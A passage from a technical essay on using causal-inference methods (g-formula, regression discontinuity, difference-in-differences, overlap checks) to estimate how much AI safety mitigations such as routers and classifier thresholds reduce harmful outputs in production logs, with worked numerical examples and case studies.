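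Police records have the same structure. Officers file a report when they stop someone, but not when they see someone and do nothing. If officers stop white civilians only for serious crimes and minority civilians for almost anything, the white civilians in the records will have posed a greater threat on average. Comparing how often officers used force against each group in the recorded stops can then hide discrimination or reverse its apparent direction. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, reanalysed stops in New York between 2003 and 2013. An analysis that ignored bias in the stops would attribute 10% of uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians to discrimination, whereas their corrected estimate was 39%. The correction relies on earlier research to estimate how many stops were discriminatory.

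They also show that the bias can remain even when analysts have measured every confounder and want the effect only for the people in the records. Applying their method to the flags shows why. If the mitigation never causes a flag, 400 messages would be flagged either way and another 600 only without the mitigation. The log does not show how the 100 harmful outputs without the mitigation are divided between these groups. The harm rate among the 400 could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 25% without the mitigation, compared with 15% with it.

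Knox and colleagues narrow such ranges by assuming that the encounters police would record in any case are at least as severe as the others. For the flags, this assumption raises the lower limit from 0% to 10%. The effect on the 400 messages could still be anything from a 10-point fall to a 5-point rise, so we cannot determine its direction. A later paper, *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, proves that one assumption offered in defence of using stop records alone holds only if selection bias and omitted-variable bias cancel exactly.

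The overall effect is much easier to recover. According to Knox and colleagues, researchers could estimate the effect of race across all encounters if they also had the total numbers of minority and white encounters within each level of the covariates. Police forces seldom have these totals, but an AI operator can count its messages without storing their text. The ratio of treated to untreated messages alone is enough to estimate the relative change in harm.

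This solution still assumes that the classifier flags every harmful output. Frauen and colleagues warn that logs often contain outcome labels for only some prompts or outputs. A mitigation may also change how harmful replies are worded, so that the classifier misses more of them and recorded harm falls faster than actual harm. The remedy is to grade a random sample of unflagged messages as well, though the sample may have to be large. If the classifier misses 20 harmful outputs in 100,000 messages, a sample of 1,000 unflagged messages will probably contain none of them.

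### Reports, bans and continued use

User reports can distort the comparison in the opposite direction from flags. If people report annoying refusals as well as harmful answers, a mitigation that increases refusals will lower the share of reports about harmful answers even if it prevents no harm.

Bans bias the estimate when an operator deletes the logs of banned accounts. Suppose the operator bans an account at its third harmful output and compares two similar groups, one with the mitigation and one without. Each group has 100 heavy users, who would each obtain three harmful outputs without the mitigation and two with it, and 200 light users, who would each obtain one in either case. The mitigation reduces the total from 500 to 400. But without it, the operator bans all the heavy users and deletes their logs, leaving 200 harmful outputs in the data. With it, nobody is banned and all 400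 remain, so the mitigation appears to double the number of harmful outputs.

Analysts sometimes keep only users who were active both before and after a launch, so that changes in the user base do not affect the comparison. But if refusals drive some people away, the mitigation has partly determined who remains in the sample. It is better to choose users by their activity before the launch and to count those who leave as producing no further harmful outputs in this product.

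Most of the variables discussed here have a version that the mitigation cannot have changed:

| Log variable | Version that is safe from the mitigation |
|---|---|
| Later prompts | the user's first message after launch |
| Conversation length | the user's average length before launch |
| Retries after a refusal | the user's retry rate before launch |
| User reports | reports the user made before launch |
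| Account bans | account status on the day before launch |
| Continued use | activity in the month before launch |
| Past flags | number of flags on the day before launch |

If the operator gives users advance notice, as OpenAI did with its router, covariates should be measured before the announcement, not just before the launch. The mitigation can also affect a conversation's opening message, because a refusal in an earlier conversation may have taught the user to phrase it differently. Such earlier conversations may be common, since 93% of conversations in Kireyev's largest sample came from network addresses that appeared more than once.

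A covariate measured before launch can still be a collider, in which case adjusting for it can cause M-bias. It also becomes less informative over time, and it doesn't exist for users who joined after launch. The most serious limitation is that a router may act on a user's current flags, and adjusting for a count of flags from before launch then leaves some of the confounding in place.

### Past flags as both result and cause

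In the ten-variable log, past flags counted as a pre-treatment covariate that affected both routing and harm. That is correct when we want the effect of the mitigation on a single message, since the user's past flags all came before that message. The analyst should usually also adjust for whether earlier messages had the mitigation, especially if a conversation tends to stay with the safer model once the router has switched it.

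The effect of using the mitigation throughout a conversation is harder to estimate. Mitigating the first message can prevent a flag, and a flag affects whether the router mitigates the second message. Epidemiologists call this treatment–confounder feedback. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* describes a standard example from HIV care before 2016, when doctors started therapy only after a patient's count of CD4 immune cells fell below a threshold. Low counts led to therapy, therapy raised later counts, and both the counts and the therapy affected the patient's health.

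Ignoring the flag leaves the second routing decision confounded. Adjusting for the flag in an ordinary regression also fails, for two reasons that Cintron, Glymour and Matthay (2021) explain in *Time-Varying Confounding*, using the example of housing subsidies and family income. The adjustment blocks the part of the earlier treatment's effect that passes through the covariate, and the covariate may be a collider between the earlier treatment and an unrecorded variable.

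### The g-formula over two turns

The statistician James Robins developed a method for this situation, the g-formula. Let A₁ and A₂ show whether the first and second messages had the mitigation, let L equal 1 if the first exchange received a flag, and let Y equal 1 if the second reply is harmful. The harm rate under a chosen pair of treatments a₁ and a₂ is

P(Y(a₁, a₂) = 1) = Σ_l P(Y = 1 | A₁ = a₁, L = l, A₂ = a₂) × P(L = l | A₁ = a₁).

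The ordinary adjustment formula weights each value of L by its share of all conversations, whereas the g-formula weights it by its share of conversations whose first message had treatment a₁. The g-formula's weights therefore reflect how the flags would be distributed under that treatment.

Suppose an operator mitigates a random half of first messages, which reduces the share of first exchanges with a flag from 40% to 20%. The router then mitigates 80% of second messages that follow a flag and 10% of the rest. Without mitigation of the second message, its reply is harmful in 10% of conversations with a flag and 2% of those without. Mitigating the second message halves both rates. The g-formula gives:

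- mitigation on neither message, 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%
- mitigation on both messages, 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%

The other two methods give quite different answers:

| Method | Harm with both messages mitigated | Harm with neither mitigated | Apparent effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | 3.67% | 3.03% | +0.63 |
| Adjusting for the flag | 2.2% | 4.4% | −2.2 |
| g-formula | 1.8% | 5.2% | −3.4 |

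The raw comparison is wrong for the same reason as in the first router example. Adjusting for the flag corrects this but leaves out the benefit of having fewer flags, which is about a third of the total effect.

The collider problem can arise even when a flag has no influence on later harm. Suppose a fifth of users are hostile, but the log does not record which ones. Mitigating the first message reduces the share of hostile users who get a flag from 80% to 40%, and the share of other users from 10% to 5%. The second reply, never mitigated here, is harmful for 10% of hostile users and 1% of others, whether or not the first message was mitigated. Yet among conversations without a flag, the second reply is harmful in 1.5% if the first message was not mitigated and 2.2% if it was, because the mitigation let more hostile users avoid a flag. Adjusting for the flag would therefore suggest that the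 mitigation increases harm by about 0.6 points. The g-formula correctly gives 2.8% either way, without using data on hostility.

Inverse probability weighting can give the same estimate. In the main example, a conversation with both messages mitigated gets a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 if it has a flag and 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20 if it doesn't. Per 100,000 conversations, there are 400 harmful outputs in the flagged group and 40 in the unflagged group, so the weighted total is 400 × 2.5 + 40 × 20 = 1,800, or 1.8% again. Cintron and colleagues also describe doubly robust methods, which combine a model of the treatment with a model of the outcome and give an unbiased estimate if either model is correct.

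Long conversations are harder to handle because the log may contain almost no evidence about mitigating every message. If the router mitigates 10% of messages in conversations without a flag, one such conversation in 100,000 will have the mitigation on five later messages in a row. The log may still contain plenty of evidence about rules closer to the router's actual behaviour, and *gfoRmula*, an R package, can estimate the effects of rules that depend on what has happened so far. In the two-turn example, the operator could mitigate every first message but only those second messages that follow a flag. The harm rate would be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.6%. This rule achieves about three-quarters of the full reduction while mitigating a fifth of second messages.

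The g-formula still requires choosing covariates. *PROTECT-Preterm*, a protocol for a study of probiotics in premature infants, relies on the same assumptions as adjusting for a single treatment, except that the covariates must be sufficient at every decision. For a router, this means recording everything that influenced each routing decision and is also related to later harm.

### Several mitigations in one regression

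Operators often run several mitigations at once. A single regression that includes them all does not correctly estimate the effect of each when one mitigation influences another. Suppose an account-level safety setting raises the share of messages that the router sends to a safer model from 30% to 80% and does nothing else. The safer model produces harmful output for 1% of messages and the ordinary model for 3%. Turning the setting on reduces the rate of harmful output from 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 3% = 2.4% to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%, a fall of one percentage point.

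A regression that includes both the setting and the routing will show an effect of zero for the setting and −2 points for routing. Both numbers are correct, but the routing number is a total effect, while the setting number is only a direct effect and leaves out the setting's effect through the router. A developer who treated the two as the same kind of effect might remove a useful setting.

Epidemiologists call this common mistake the Table 2 fallacy, after the place in a paper where such results usually appear. *Confounder adjustment in observational studies investigating multiple risk factors* (Gao, Xiang et al., 2025) examined 162 studies of heart disease, diabetes and dementia. More than 70% put all the risk factors into one model. Only ten studies chose confounders separately for each factor, and only two of the 162 used a causal graph to choose confounders. The paper did not measure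 how much bias resulted.

They recommend a separate adjustment for each factor. To estimate the setting's total effect, an analyst would leave out routing, because routing is a result of the setting. To estimate routing's effect, the analyst would include the setting if it also affected harm other than through routing. Using one model to estimate both effects is reasonable when neither mitigation influences the other and they share confounders. The two total effects in the example should not be added, since the setting's one-point reduction comes entirely from routing.

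## How users and prompts came to receive the mitigation

In the last example, the account setting changed how often the router acted because someone had written code to make it do so. Developers can often look up why a message received the mitigation, whereas epidemiologists can seldom look up why a patient was given a prescription.

Much of the argument over small and large covariate sets assumes that nobody knows the assignment rule. When the rule is written in code and the log holds all its inputs, those inputs are a sufficient set, but overlap becomes a problem. The rule treats all messages with the same inputs alike, so an analyst who adjusts for the inputs has no treated and untreated messages left to compare. Messages with identical inputs can differ in treatment only if the operator added randomness, which is harmless, or if something outside the rule interfered, which can bias the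 estimate.

### A classifier threshold

Suppose a router gives each prompt P a risk score S between 0 and 1 and applies the mitigation A whenever the score is at least 0.8. The graph is P → S → A, with arrows from P and A to harm Y. Adjusting for the score alone is enough to remove confounding, because the only back-door path from A to Y runs through it. But every prompt scoring at least 0.8 receives the mitigation and no prompt below 0.8 does, so there is no overlap between treated and untreated prompts at any score.

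Adjusting for every available covariate does not help, because the messages at any given score will be all treated or all untreated even if an analyst splits them further by country, language and account age. If the analyst leaves out the score, most groups will contain both treated and untreated messages and a plot of propensity scores will look reassuring, but the treated messages in each group will still be the riskier ones.

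When a mitigation applies only above a score threshold, regression discontinuity can be used to estimate its effect. If the threshold is 0.80, for example, a message that scores 0.81 is hardly riskier than one that scores 0.79, but only the first gets the mitigation. The analyst estimates the harm rate just above and just below the threshold and takes the difference as the effect. This works if the harm rate would have changed smoothly with the score without the mitigation.

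In practice some messages below the threshold get the mitigation anyway, perhaps because of a keyword rule, and some above it escape. The design is then called fuzzy, and the estimate is

(jump in the harm rate at the threshold) / (jump in the share of messages treated).

If the harm rate drops from 2.4% to 1.6% at the threshold while the treated share rises from 5% to 85%, the effect is −0.8 percentage points divided by 0.8, or −1 percentage point. This is the same calculation as for random rollout buckets, with the side of the threshold as the instrument. It measures the effect on messages near the threshold whose treatment depends on which side they fall on.

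### Automated moderation of Facebook comments

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used a fuzzy design to test whether automated moderation changed what people wrote next. The data were 412 million public comments that adult users in the United States posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. The system hid comments that scored above one threshold. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned its writer.

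For each user, and separately for each thread, they took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold, and gave more weight to comments closer to it. They then counted later comments and later interventions, meaning comments that the system hid or deleted. Deletion had these effects:

| Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later comments in threads with up to 20 comments | 27.7 | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 |
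| Later interventions in those threads | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| First-time offenders' comments over 7 days | 13 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 |
| Interventions against them over 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |

The effect on threads extended beyond the person whose comment was deleted. Excluding that person's later comments, interventions still fell by 0.88. Over 28 days, first-time offenders went back to commenting about as much as before, but the system intervened against them 0.19 fewer times. Deletion had no detectable effect in longer threads, and hiding had no detectable effect anywhere.

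Part of the fall in interventions came from people writing less. If we apply the 7-day effects to the averages just below the threshold, interventions per user fall by about half, but interventions per comment fall by only about a quarter, from 1.8% to 1.3%. A developer who evaluates a chatbot filter this way has to decide which of these two measures matters.

The researchers also tested for an unusual number of comments just below the threshold, in case users knew their scores and reworded comments to stay under it, and found none. They then repeated the whole analysis on users' behaviour before the selected comment, which deletion could not have affected, and found no significant jumps at the threshold.

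The long list of pre-treatment covariates that the inclusive camp favours is useful for that second check. None of them should jump at the threshold, and a jump in any of them is a warning. Adding them to the model is also fairly safe here. Close to the threshold, the side on which a message falls is unrelated to anything fixed beforehand, including a collider such as two-factor login, so adjusting for these covariates can improve precision and adds almost no bias.

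Rewording is a more serious threat with chatbots than it was on Facebook. When the model refuses a prompt, the user can see the refusal and try again at once, as many did in Kireyev's data. Some of these retries will score just below the threshold, so the group there will mix persistent users with ordinary ones. An analyst can avoid this by using only each user's first request, which comes before any refusal.

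A more basic limitation is that the estimate applies only at the threshold. Messages there are the mildest that the router treats, while most of the harm may come from messages with far higher scores. A developer can therefore use the design to decide whether to move the threshold slightly, but not to estimate how much harm the router prevents in total. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues face a similar restriction. They add that comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden, so they compared deletion with hiding, not with doing nothing. The method also discards most of the data. Their 7-day analysis of first-time offenders kept 162,149 of 412 million comments, one per user.

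### A threshold that moves

Operators adjust their thresholds, and each change creates a new comparison. Suppose an operator lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. Messages that score between 0.6 and 0.8 then receive the mitigation for the first time, while those between 0.4 and 0.6 still do not:

| Score band | Harm rate before | Harm rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8, newly treated | 2.0% | 1.1% |
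| 0.4 to 0.6, untreated throughout | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The date D now affects the mitigation, and it may also affect harm, since the underlying model and the requests change over time. The sufficient adjustment set is therefore {S, D}. Adjusting for the score S alone compares requests in the newly treated score band with earlier requests in the same band. Adjusting for both S and D leaves no overlap, because requests with the same score and date are either all treated or all untreated.

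The raw comparison gives a 45% reduction. But harm also fell in the band that the mitigation never touched, so something else was reducing it. Difference-in-differences uses the change in the untreated band to estimate what would have happened in the treated one. Analysts can carry that change over in percentage points or as a proportion, and the answers differ:

| Method | Expected rate without the mitigation | Estimated reduction | Assumption about the newly treated band |
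|---|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | 2.0% | 45% | harm would have stayed the same |
| Difference-in-differences | 1.9% | 42% | harm would have fallen by the same 0.1 points |
| Ratio version | 1.67% | 34% | harm would have fallen by the same sixth |

The last two assumptions cannot both be true if the bands start at different rates and something has changed those rates. If a model update makes refusals more likely for every kind of harmful request, it probably reduces harm roughly in proportion, so the ratio version fits better. If the operator corrects a grading error that had wrongly marked one response in a thousand as harmful in every band, the measured rate falls by the same number of percentage points in each band. Data from the weeks before the change can help decide between the assumptions by showing whether the two bands' rates used to rise and fall by similar amounts or similar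 proportions.

Both versions also need a given score to keep the same meaning. If the operator retrained the classifier on the day the threshold moved, the band from 0.6 to 0.8 contains different kinds of messages before and after. If users reword refused prompts until they score below 0.6, the mitigation raises harm in the untreated band, and the comparison exaggerates the benefit.

Using the untreated band also makes the estimate less precise. With 10,000 messages in each of the four cells, the raw reduction has a 95% interval of about 31% to 56%. The interval for the ratio version is wider, from a 57% fall to a 2% rise, mainly because the untreated band had only 60 harmful outputs before the change and 50 after it. A developer can narrow the interval by using a larger untreated band, but the extra messages will be less similar to the treated ones.

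### A dated launch

Many mitigations reach everyone on the same day. The date then determines whether a message receives the mitigation. It can also affect harm through the prompts that users send (D → P → Y) and through other product changes, M (D → M → Y). The date alone is a sufficient set, but there is no overlap, because every message before the launch is untreated and every message after it is treated.

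Adjusting for every covariate means adjusting for the date, which leaves no usable estimate. Adjusting for everything except the date can remove the effect of a shift in prompts. If nothing else changed at the launch, this is enough, and the date should be left out. If other safeguards launched with the mitigation, no covariate can separate their effects from the mitigation's, and the estimate will measure the combined effect.

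OpenAI's report of October 2025 that undesired responses had become 65% to 80% less common is a comparison of this kind. OpenAI published three sorts of figures together, with different baselines:

| Area | Fall in production traffic, against GPT-5 of 15 August | Fall as rated by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Compliance in offline tests, previous GPT-5 → new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27% → 92% |
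| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% → 97% |

Only the production column covers real use. The clinicians' baseline was GPT-4o, an older model than the one the update replaced, so their figures can't be used to check the production figures. The clinicians also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

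The offline tests gave the old and new models the same prompts, which removes confounding by prompt mix. Failures fell by 89%, 61% and 94%. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the tests were built around cases that existing models did not handle well. A new model that was no better overall, but had different weak points, would tend to score higher on such a test. The tests are good evidence that the model improved on hard cases, but they don't reliably show how much harm fell among ordinary users.

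The addendum repeats the claim of 65% to 80% but does not describe how OpenAI measured production traffic. It mentions no adjustment for prompt mix, and the main announcement does not describe one either. The addendum's results are all offline and compare the 15 August model with the 3 October model.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of messages about psychosis or mania are hard cases, which draw an undesired response 30% of the time, while the rest draw one 2% of the time. For a change in prompts alone to produce a 65% fall, the hard share would have to drop from 30% to about 6% in seven weeks. That is implausible, since the large shift that Hicke and Tomlinson found for Bing Copilot was 13 points over about five months. A drop to 25% is easier to believe, and it would make a true reduction of 60% look like 65%.

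A change in measurement could distort the estimate more. Suppose OpenAI refined its detector between the two periods so that it found twice as many sensitive messages, and the added ones were mild enough that both models handled them well. The measured failure rate would halve even if the model had not improved, and a true reduction of 30% would appear as 65%. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can significantly affect its figures for such rare conversations, but did not say whether it used the same detector and grader in both periods.

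Around the same time, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, routed sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks in long sessions. The routing may have changed which messages the default model received, and the reminders may have shortened long conversations, which OpenAI describes as particularly challenging. Other kinds of harm would not make a clean untreated comparison either, because the new model scored better in eight of the nine addendum categories unrelated to mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance.

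The model very probably became safer in sensitive conversations, but the published figures do not show by how much.

### A staged rollout

When a mitigation launches in one region before another, some users remain untreated until the last region joins. Region and date both affect whether a user receives the mitigation. Region also affects harm through language and the kinds of requests people make, and date affects it through model updates. Adjusting for {region, date} is sufficient. But if the operator switches whole regions at once, each combination of region and date is entirely treated or entirely untreated.

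Difference-in-differences can help here too, by comparing the change in a region that has just launched with the change in one that has not. It assumes that harm would have followed the same trend in both regions without the launch. A common shortcut puts all the regions and weeks into one regression with a separate term for each region and each week. This can give a badly wrong estimate when the mitigation's effect grows over time, even though the regression seems to adjust for the sufficient set.

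Suppose harm would be 1% in two equally large regions throughout. The mitigation removes 0.2 points in its first week and 0.6 points from its second week, as users learn that certain requests no longer work. The North launches in week 2 and the South in week 3:

| Region | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| South | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The regression estimates the mitigation's effect as exactly zero because it averages two comparisons. From week 1 to week 2, harm falls by 0.2 points in the North and not at all in the South, which correctly suggests an effect of −0.2. From week 2 to week 3, harm falls by 0.2 points in the South but by 0.4 in the North, so the South's launch appears to have increased harm by 0.2. The second comparison is wrong because it uses the North as an untreated region after the mitigation had launched there. An analyst should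 compare each newly launched region only with regions still waiting, so the last region to launch has no valid comparison.

Adding more covariates to the regression would not solve this. Covariates are useful for adjusting for changes in prompt mix that affect only one region, such as those caused by an election or the start of a school year.

If the operator instead turns on the mitigation for a random fifth of accounts in every region, adjusting for {region, date} is sufficient and overlap is good. If staff can override the random choice, the rollout bucket can be used as an instrument, with the same calculation and under the same conditions as described earlier.

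A rollout by app version resembles a rollout by region, except that users partly choose their version. People who install updates promptly may also write different prompts, which creates the path A ← version ← habits → prompt → harm. If version affects harm in no other way, adjusting for the prompts and the date is enough. Otherwise the analyst must adjust for version too, which brings back the overlap problem with old versions. An operator can prevent this by shipping the mitigation switched off and later turning it on for some accounts before others.

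### A setting that users choose or the system infers

Some mitigations are applied based on a user's actual or apparent characteristics. OpenAI described a planned system that would predict whether a ChatGPT user is over 18 and direct those it identifies as younger to a more protected version. When the prediction is uncertain, the user would get the under-18 version, and adults could verify their age to leave it.

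The first step is another threshold rule. Account activity affects the age prediction, which determines the initial assignment, and may also indicate what kinds of requests the user makes. Adjusting for the prediction and its confidence is therefore sufficient to account for the initial assignment, but it leaves no overlap, because users with the same values all receive the same assignment. Regression discontinuity at the confidence cut-off could estimate the effect on adults whom the system can barely classify, but hardly the effect on the teenagers it is meant to protect.

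Age verification lets users affect which version they receive. Suppose 10,000 messages come from adults whose age the system cannot determine. Of these, 2,000 come from people who verify their age to get the adult features, and 2% of those messages lead to harmful outputs. The other 8,000 come from people who don't verify and so receive the protected version, and 0.5% of those messages lead to harmful outputs. Even if the protected version has no effect, its messages will have a 75% lower rate of harmful outputs. This bias runs in the opposite direction from the first router example, where the mitigation went to the riskier messages.

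Adjusting for the age prediction does not help with this group, since all of its members have similar predictions. Adjusting for verification leaves no overlap, because only those who verified are unprotected. A fuzzy regression discontinuity avoids having to choose between these adjustments by comparing everyone just above the cut-off with everyone just below it, whether or not they later verified.

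Parental controls have no such threshold. Parents can link an account with their teenager's permission, disable memory, set quiet hours and receive alerts about possible self-harm. Some parents may link an account because they have already seen signs of trouble, which would make the controls look harmful. Others may do so because they are generally careful, which would make the controls look effective. The graph therefore has arrows from the family's circumstances, which the log does not record, to both the controls and what the teenager writes, and from there to harm.

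If those circumstances affect harm only through the conversation, adjusting for its prompts and earlier turns removes the confounding, provided the controls have not already changed them. Otherwise, the log may contain no sufficient set of covariates. The case for the inclusive view is strongest here because nobody can read the assignment rule from the code. An analyst does better to adjust for many possible signs of the family's reasons, such as earlier flags, topics and hours of use, all measured before the accounts were linked. Quiet hours prevent late-night messages altogether, so the analyst should count harm per teenager, not per message.

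### Traffic that never had the mitigation

Sometimes a whole group of users never receives a mitigation, which makes the group look like a natural comparison. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes such a case from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access without these classifiers and generated about 133 million exchanges.

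The developer had written the assignment rule but did not know how it worked in practice. A flag meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's main worry is that the case is a sign of other similar mistakes. Operators can look for them by recording whether the mitigation ran on each message, then comparing the share of messages treated at each input value with what the rule predicts. Even that check would have missed this traffic, because the flag kept it out of the logs. An analyst who used only the ordinary review data would have seen no harmful outputs from the unfiltered group and might have concluded that the filters made things worse.

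Anthropic later ran a model over every message people had sent during the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Constantin reports that 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, which means deliberately testing a model's defences. Dividing the flagged transcripts by the 133 million exchanges and comparing the result with public traffic would therefore mostly measure how much red-teaming Anthropic had commissioned.

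In the graph, the group determines both whether the classifiers run and what people write. Adjusting for group membership is sufficient to remove confounding, but it leaves no overlap between exchanges with and without the classifiers. Adding more covariates or another 133 million exchanges would not fix this. Because the classifiers were introduced on contractor traffic in April 2026, the analyst can compare contractors' exchanges before and after that date. This comparison has the usual weaknesses of one based on a launch date, and red-teaming assignments also vary from month to month. The analyst can instead leave the group out and compare contractors' prompts with public prompts of the same content. This is valid if the group affects harmful outputs only through what people write, but it requires adjusting for the text itself.

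## Whether the text of a prompt can serve as a covariate

If an analyst could adjust for everything the model read before it replied, the reason a message received the mitigation might no longer matter. That would help most in cases such as parental controls, where nobody can look up the reason in the code. But the approach needs unusually complete logs, and overlap is a problem when the router also reads the prompt.

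### The argument from what the model receives

The argument has three premises:

1. A model's response depends only on the context it receives, the model version, the mitigation and chance.
2. A user's traits can therefore affect the response only through the context.
3. Whether a response is harmful depends only on the context and the response.

If all three hold, two messages with the same context and model version have the same chance of a harmful response under the same treatment, whoever sent them. The full context and the model version are then a sufficient set of covariates for the next response. Adding the date covers unrecorded changes. "Context" here means the prompt, the earlier conversation, any retrieved documents and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), all as they stood before the mitigation acted.

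Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, state the second premise as a formal assumption that, given the context and the chosen model, the output is independent of the user's hidden state. They consider this natural for stateless systems, which carry nothing over between requests, but expect it to fail over several rounds of conversation. An analyst can avoid this problem by studying one response at a time, with the whole preceding conversation as its context.

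### Testing the premises

A chatbot with a memory feature adds notes from earlier conversations to the context. If the log holds the prompt but not the notes, the user's history can confound the estimate, because it can affect the response through the notes and the router through past flags. Hidden system prompts can cause a similar problem, since an employer might switch on the mitigation for its staff and also write instructions that make the model more cautious. The argument still holds in both cases, because the notes and instructions are part of what the model receives, but the operator has to store the full context, not just the visible prompt.

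Changes in serving can bias the estimate even within a day. Suppose that at busy times an operator skips the router to save time and also runs a compressed version of the model. Load then affects both whether the mitigation is applied and how the model responds, even among messages with the same text and date. The log needs to record which version of the model answered each message, not just the product name.

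The argument also holds only if the randomness in the model's wording is unrelated to the mitigation. This is reasonable for a router, which acts before the response exists. It is false for an output filter if "treated" means that the filter intervened, because it intervenes on the worst drafts. An analyst can avoid the problem by counting a message as treated whenever the filter was switched on.

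The third premise fails when harm depends on who the user is. Suppose many people send the same question about rapid weight loss, and a fifth of them have an eating disorder that only their account history reveals. The model gives a detailed plan half the time, with or without the mitigation, and the plan harms only the users with the disorder. A router that reads account history applies the mitigation to 80% of messages from users with the disorder and 10% of messages from everyone else. The harm rate is then 33% among treated messages and 2.6% among untreated ones, although the prompts are identical and the mitigation has no effect. Graders who judged only the text would find a detailed plan in half of each group and correctly conclude that the mitigation made no difference to what the model wrote. To measure harm to users, the analyst must also adjust for account history.

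User ratings have the same weakness. In an example from Jin and Syrgkanis, a reader who likes concise prose chooses a model known for it and then rates its output higher. Adjusting for the context does not remove this confounding, so Jin and Syrgkanis rely on a small randomised experiment to learn how people score outputs.

This helps explain why Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and logged context suffice. Their routing example measures utility, such as a preference score minus a penalty for delay, and preferences depend on the user. They suggest exploring partial identification, which gives a range of possible effects when the data do not determine a single value. The case that the prompt and context suffice is much stronger for harm that graders judge from the text alone, provided the log contains the full context.

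### When the router reads the same text

When a router assigns treatment by applying a fixed rule to the prompt, controlling for the full text leaves no overlap between treated and untreated requests. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes the same problem for treatments that are features of a text, such as its tone. In that case, controlling for a full embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text) makes the probability of treatment always 0 or 1.

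Adjusting for risk alone can work better than adjusting for a prompt's full text. Suppose the router in the first example applied the mitigation whenever a prompt contained certain alarming words, which appear in 80% of high-risk prompts and 10% of low-risk ones, including harmless questions about how to "kill" a computer process. The text then determines which prompts are treated, so adjusting for all of it leaves no overlap. Adjusting for risk alone leaves plenty of overlap and correctly shows that the mitigation halves harm.

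This method works only if the alarming words are unrelated to harm among prompts of equal risk, so that they can serve as an instrument. If they mark the worst of the high-risk prompts, some confounding remains. The method also depends on the router making mistakes, because with a perfect router the treated and untreated prompts would not overlap in risk either.

### Overlap with many covariates

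Overlap can fail even without a fixed rule. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), extra covariates usually make it more plausible that no confounding remains, but they also make treatment more predictable, which makes overlap less plausible. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) worked out how restrictive the overlap assumption is when there are many covariates.

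They start from strict overlap, which requires every propensity score to lie between some small number e and 1 − e. Many modern estimators need this condition, because their variance can grow without limit if scores approach 0 or 1. Suppose half of all messages are treated, and there are p uncorrelated covariates, each with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Strict overlap then implies that the average difference between the treated and untreated means is at most

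√(1/(e(1 − e)) − 4) / √p.

With e = 0.1, the limit is 2.67 standard deviations for one covariate, 0.27 for 100, and 0.08 for 1,024, the number Kireyev used to represent each opening message. With that many covariates, the two groups would have to be nearly balanced before any adjustment. The limit shrinks more slowly, or not at all, when the covariates are strongly correlated, as the numbers in a text embedding often are. Collecting more messages does not raise the limit, because it applies to the whole population and not a sample.

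An analyst can check for strict overlap by training a classifier to predict treatment from the covariates. Under strict overlap, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − e, where e is the lower bound on the propensity scores. If a classifier predicts routing from prompt text with 99% accuracy, at most 10% of messages can have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9, because that share cannot exceed the classifier's 1% error rate divided by 0.1. Discarding the rest would restore overlap, but the analyst would then be estimating the mitigation's effect only on messages whose routing is hard to predict from their text. D'Amour and colleagues suggest changing the covariates instead, by removing information about assignment that is not needed to control confounding.

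An operator can prevent the problem by adding randomness to the routing. If the router treats 90% of high-scoring messages and 10% of low-scoring ones, regardless of their other content, overlap in the score guarantees overlap in the whole text. Adjusting for the score is then also sufficient, and adjusting for the text mainly improves precision.

Text can also make overlap look poor when it is good. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulated a treatment that depended on one hidden confounder and had good overlap. They estimated propensity scores from many sparse, redundant variables that reflected the confounder, as words do. The more of these variables they used, the more often the scores fell below 0.03 or above 0.97. In this case, a shorter description of the text can solve the problem without losing anything useful.

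### What a summary of the text must keep

Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, prove that if the whole text is sufficient, a summary is sufficient when it preserves any one of the following:

1. the expected outcome with and without treatment
2. the probability of treatment
3. the part of the information that is relevant to both

The router's own risk score meets the second condition if the router uses nothing else from the text. The score can omit everything about harm that the router doesn't use, but it leaves no overlap if the router applies a fixed threshold. A risk score from a separate classifier is meant to meet the first condition. It may leave overlap, but it omits whatever that classifier doesn't detect.

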